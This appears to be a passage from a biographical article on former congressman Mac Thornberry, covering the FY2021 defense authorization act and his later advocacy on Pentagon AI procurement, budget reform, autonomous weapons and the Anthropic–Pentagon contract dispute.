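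The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, had two years to develop a framework for managing the risks of AI systems. It was to define terms such as "explainability" and "safety" and set standards for judging whether a system is trustworthy. Under the act, this guidance was voluntary for companies. The Armed Services Committee did not oversee most of these agencies.

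The commission's most expensive request was for Congress to double funding for non-defense AI research to $2 billion at once. A defense authorization act could not provide that money.

### The name, the veto and the override

Congress named the law the William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021. The text that the House took up on July 20, 2020, already had that name (Congressional Record, 2020). Democrats controlled the House, so the party that had beaten him on the previous year's bill agreed to the honor. The House passed the bill that month by 295 to 125, a far wider margin than in 2019.

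The act was named for Thornberry as a tribute on his retirement, and the name is little evidence of who wrote its contents. It continued the use of a separate war account, which he had tried to end as chairman. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), the act authorized $69 billion for that account. The administration had requested the same amount and intended $16 billion of it for routine costs. In all, the act authorized $731.6 billion, almost exactly what President Trump had requested. But it added $2.29 billion for a second attack submarine, and Thornberry's Indo-Pacific draft had called for more attack submarines.

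Both chambers approved the final text in December, the House by 335 to 78 and the Senate by 84 to 13. Trump vetoed it on December 23. He objected to a process for renaming bases that honored Confederate officers and to limits on his power to withdraw troops from Europe, Africa and South Korea. He also wanted the bill to revise Section 230 of the Communications Act, which protects internet companies from many lawsuits over their users' posts, but the negotiators had left that out. None of these objections concerned AI or the Pacific fund.

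Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. The House voted 322 to 87 to override on December 28, and the Senate voted 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021. The act became law two days before Thornberry's last term ended. Ronny Jackson, a former White House physician, succeeded him in the House, and Mike Rogers became the committee's ranking member.

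## Work and views on military AI after Congress, 2021–2026

After leaving the House in January 2021, Thornberry kept working on getting new technology to the military sooner. He advised the Pentagon and several nonprofits, joined the boards of defense companies, and gave his views on artificial intelligence in articles and talks.

### The Defense Innovation Board

In October 2022 the Pentagon revived the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel that Eric Schmidt once led and that had not met for two years. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg became its chairman. Reilly (2022), in *Defense Innovation Board membership includes Thornberry, Roper, Gordon*, listed Thornberry among the seven appointees.

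The board later made more than 150 recommendations on eight subjects that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had assigned. At a public meeting on January 13, 2025, Bloomberg said the Pentagon had carried out 40 percent of the initial recommendations by the end of 2024 (Defense Innovation Board, 2025).

At the same meeting Thornberry presented the Defense Innovation Board's *A Pathway to Scaling Unmanned Weapon Systems* (2025), a study of drones and other unmanned weapons. He had worked on it with Sue Gordon, a former intelligence official, Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Charles Phillips, a technology executive. The board interviewed more than 150 people, including Pentagon leaders, service members and company founders. It concluded that the United States had lost ground to other countries in making and using these weapons, mainly because of slow organization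 rather than technical difficulty.

Companies told the board that they did not know which drones the Pentagon wanted or how many. One manufacturer had supplied about 1,000 in a year without ever receiving an order for more than 100. Small orders raised prices, delayed deliveries and left troops with too few drones to train with. Thornberry described a catch-22 in which the military cannot know what it needs until it has a large number of drones to experiment with. His answer was to "buy a lot of something and just get going."

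The study proposed creating a single Pentagon office for small unmanned systems and halving the usual time for early production. It also proposed that the services treat some drones like artillery shells, as supplies that troops use up. It recommended letting program managers switch quickly to better products, and giving successful manufacturers longer-term funding so that private investors would back them. These two recommendations are hard to combine, because a manager who can drop a drone as soon as a better one appears cannot promise its maker years of orders. The study left the funding mechanism for the Pentagon and Congress to work out.

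Thornberry resigned from the board on the day he presented the study, according to *Bloomberg and others exit DOD advisory boards* (Bertuca, 2025). Bloomberg and Mullen left the same week. President Trump, who had removed perceived opponents from such boards late in his first term, was about to return to office, but Bertuca gave no reason for Thornberry's departure. RedState's *Hegseth Expands Elite Defense Science Board With Battle-Tested Warriors and Tech Titans* (2026) reported that the Pentagon merged the board with the older Defense Science Board in 2026.

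### Nonprofit boards and defense companies

Thornberry is a principal at WestExec, a Washington consultancy. According to the firm's biography, *The Honorable Mac Thornberry*, he chairs the National Security Advisory Board at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon. He also advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to continue the work of the AI Commission. The National Defense Industrial Association, a nonprofit with many members that sell to the Pentagon, lists him as chairman of its Emerging Technologies Institute in *The Honorable William "Mac" Thornberry*.

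Thornberry joined the board of Booz Allen Hamilton on April 1, 2024. According to Booz Allen, he was already chairman of CAE USA, which provides military training and flight simulators, and a director of Fortinet Federal, which sells network security to government agencies. Booz Allen, by far the largest of his known business connections, had about 33,800 employees at the end of 2023 and advertises its expertise in AI and cybersecurity to defense and intelligence agencies.

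For the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, Booz Allen paid Thornberry $120,000 in cash and 2,020 shares of restricted stock worth $225,089, a total of $345,089. This was the standard package for an outside director. Booz Allen's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) also shows that directors have five years to accumulate company stock worth five times their annual cash retainer, or $600,000 for Thornberry. He sits on the board's compensation and nominating committees, and the company nominated him for another year at its July 2026 meeting.

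All three companies can gain when the Pentagon spends more on technology or makes it easier to buy. Thornberry was already a Booz Allen director when he presented the drone study, which called for both. He began campaigning for faster purchasing long before he took these jobs, so they do not explain the campaign, but since 2021 he has often argued for policies that could benefit companies that pay him.

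### Private companies and voluntary partnership

Thornberry argues that the Pentagon should change how it works with AI because private companies lead the field. In his October 2021 talk with Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, he called the companies' lead a fundamental change. The government had always paid large contractors to do military research, but an AI company can succeed without the government as a customer. He said that if budgets and regulations made the Pentagon too difficult to deal with, such companies would choose not to work with it and the United States would lose its race with China.

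The Chinese government can direct private companies or take what they make. Thornberry wanted the United States to rely on voluntary partnerships instead. He argued that government contracts would give companies a second source of income, and that they had a moral obligation to join because the country's system had given them the chance to succeed.

He thought the government had to fix its own computer systems first. He said the Pentagon had repeatedly failed its financial audit because so many of its computer systems could not exchange information. He expected the same problem to hold back AI, since an algorithm cannot use data it cannot read. This was the biggest lesson he took from the AI Commission, and he cautioned Congress about taking money from the Pentagon's information technology budget.

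Thornberry thought the United States was more innovative than China, so he doubted some people's belief that China would inevitably win because its surveillance system collects so much data. But he agreed that American systems need enough usable data to train on. He said it was "too close to call" whether the United States would change its own system fast enough to defend itself.

### The two-year budget cycle

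In *How Congress must reform its budget process to compete against China in AI* (July 2021), Thornberry welcomed the Biden administration's request for a record $112 billion for defense research and development but said that more money alone would not be enough. He supported the AI Commission's proposal for a dedicated AI fund, according to Acquisition Talk's *Mac Thornberry backs NSCAI recommendations on budget reform* (2021). The fund would help companies cross the "valley of death," the often years-long gap between the Pentagon's payment for developing a product and its first payment for producing it. Few companies can keep paying their workers during that gap.

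Thornberry (2023) made his argument most fully in *Can We Buy Like We Talk?*, a chapter in a book from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. He traced the problem to the budget system that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara brought to the Pentagon in the early 1960s. Officials must request money about two years before they can spend it and describe in detail what they will buy. That can work for a ship, which takes years to build, but it suits software badly, as Schmidt had told Thornberry's committee in 2018.

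If an Army officer decides in October 2026 that her unit needs AI software to find faults in helicopter maintenance records, her request goes into the budget for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 6.7 times in the 24 months before her money arrives, a roughly hundredfold increase. If the models she studied could handle one-hour tasks, those on sale in 2028 could handle tasks of about 100 hours, and her specification would be outdated.

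This is only an illustration, because the trend may change and METR's tasks differ from helicopter maintenance. But the two-year wait would be a problem even if progress were much slower, and it can easily get longer. If Congress has not passed a budget by October 1, the Pentagon operates under a continuing resolution, which generally bars new programs. Thornberry's chapter cites GAO's finding that the federal government had operated under such resolutions in all but three of the previous 46 years.

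He favored a "portfolio" approach, which the AI Commission had recommended. Congress would approve a sum for a group of related capabilities, such as AI applications, and the office in charge could decide what to buy with it. The usual legal division between money for research, purchases and operations would not apply. The office could, for example, buy the best maintenance software available in 2026 and replace it the next year if a better product came out.

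### Who controls the money

At the start of the chapter, Thornberry pointed out that the Constitution gives Congress control of spending, which flexible funding could weaken. To address this, he proposed requiring the Pentagon to report every purchase. He admitted that Congress would need to "loosen the control strings a bit" on advance approvals, and he said the approach would not suit many kinds of equipment.

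Congress receives a report on a purchase after the Pentagon has made it. That may be enough oversight for a software license, since Congress can refuse to pay for the next one. It is a weaker check on a large weapons order, which creates jobs and contracts that are hard to cancel. The strength of the check therefore depends largely on the size of the fund and what it can buy, and his chapter set no limit on either.

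Thornberry also recognized that flexible money might change little, because culture and incentives could cancel out a good law. He wrote that some officials had made a real difference with the powers Congress gave them while he was chairman, but that many others had kept to the traditional path. He called for a greater willingness to fail early and to accept equipment that meets 70 percent of the need, and for Congress not to add new rules after every mistake.

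The military services are another obstacle, because they make nearly all the decisions about which weapons to buy. The Pentagon's research chief had named 14 critical technologies, but the data company Govini examined signed contracts and found that spending on many of these technologies had not risen in line with that guidance. An AI fund would avoid this problem only if someone outside the services controlled it or the services wanted what it paid for.

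Congress has taken limited steps toward flexible funding. Its fiscal 2021 appropriations let a small group of software programs pay for development, purchases and operations from a single account. The fiscal 2023 NDAA allowed multiyear contracts for certain missiles and ammunition. Those contracts gave manufacturers a reason to expand their factories, but they commit the Pentagon to a product for longer, while a buyer of AI needs shorter commitments. In January 2025 the Defense Innovation Board was still asking the Pentagon and Congress to agree on a flexible mechanism "with transparency back to Congress."

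For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields unmanned systems, up from $225 million the year before. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, gave those figures at a hearing, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The request is about half the size of the research budget that Thornberry had welcomed in 2021. Letting officials choose freely what to buy with that much money would transfer far more power to them than the AI fund he first supported.

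### Autonomous weapons and the race with China

In the Scale AI talk, Thornberry brought up the fear that China will build weapons that fire without any human decision and that the United States will have to match them. He said the AI Commission had done "a great job" of analyzing how the country could advance in AI without losing the competition or giving up its values.

In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it did not expect Russia or China to keep to one. It judged that such weapons could comply with the laws of war if their makers designed and tested them properly and a human commander or operator authorized their use. It also urged the United States to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

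These safeguards depend on careful testing and on people having time to think, and a race puts pressure on both. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, reported that American forces used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, or one every 86 seconds. The figure shows how much checking human reviewers must now do, though it does not show that anyone approved a strike carelessly, since many people can review targets at once. Ernst warned at her hearing that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "was not designed to contemplate."

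Some critics reject the idea of a race altogether. At a Texas Tribune event in September 2026, Representative Jodey Arrington, another Texas Republican, said that the country should err on the side of innovation and had to beat China. A former chief executive of the job-search company Indeed called that argument false, according to *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* (Foxhall and Dey, 2026). Others accept the military competition but fear what it might lead to. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, urged a House committee to break down the barriers that keep AI from American troops. He also told the committee that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "cannot be won – only survived," and suggested talks with China and perhaps a treaty.

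Beall's testimony shows that someone can want the Pentagon to buy AI faster and still want limits on the most powerful systems. Thornberry has argued at length for speed but has said little about limits beyond praising the commission. His main safeguard for flexible funding is to report every purchase to Congress, which would show what the Pentagon had bought but not whether it was safe to use. He has made no known public statement in 2025 or 2026 on loss of control or other AI safety risks.

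Thornberry wanted the public to debate AI, and he thought Congress should lead the debate by holding many hearings on where the technology was going and how the military could use it ethically. One reason was his worry about foreign misinformation. He said in 2021 that China or Russia might frighten Americans about AI and so set back American work in a way they could not achieve directly, but he gave no example involving AI. His argument could lead officials to dismiss a well-founded fear as foreign propaganda, though open hearings are a reasonable way to tell the two apart.

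Congress has held some of the hearings Thornberry wanted. At one in spring 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" in AI, while some Democratic lawmakers worried that the military was ignoring important guardrails, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). That autumn, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called on lawmakers to write such guardrails into the fiscal 2027 NDAA.

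### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the terms for military use of Claude. The company wanted its contract to rule out widespread surveillance of Americans and the control of autonomous weapons without a human in the chain of decisions. The government held that a contractor could insist only that the military use its product lawfully, as Kendall explained in *What Both Anthropic and the Pentagon Get Wrong*. Anthropic refused to give way, and President Trump said he planned to order a federal ban on its AI, according to Fox News.

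Thornberry had expected partnerships to fail because the government was slow and hard to work with, but Anthropic and the military instead disagreed about who should decide what Anthropic's model could do. Anthropic was willing to sell, and the military found the model useful enough to rely on in a war. Thornberry's 2021 argument partly supports each side. If partnership is voluntary, either side may refuse terms it dislikes. But he also said that successful companies owe the country their help, and he did not discuss a company that wants to help only within limits.

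The Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with other companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Oracle, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and said they had accepted "lawful operational use," according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. These agreements are good evidence for Thornberry's belief that the United States can get military AI without ordering companies to supply it. A federal ban is harder to reconcile with his view. Declining to buy from a company is an ordinary business decision, but barring it from the whole government over a contract dispute could make other companies wary of working with the Pentagon.

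Some retired officers drew the opposite lesson, that the government depends too much on private companies. Maginnis (2026), in *Pentagon's AI battle*, argued that the government must own its core military algorithms instead of leasing them. Dees (2026), in *A retired general's warning*, likewise objected to fighting an AI arms race with technology that the country does not control. Ownership would prevent a supplier from setting conditions, but the government would then have to keep pace with the leading companies. Thornberry argued for partnership because he believed the government could not do that alone.

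Kendall, secretary of the Air Force under President Biden, wanted Congress to pass strong AI rules that would apply to every company. Requiring that AI be used lawfully protects the public only as well as the law does, so his proposal would use legislation to settle questions that Anthropic had tried to settle by contract. It would also give Congress the leading role that Thornberry wanted it to have in 2021. Thornberry has made no known public comment on the dispute.
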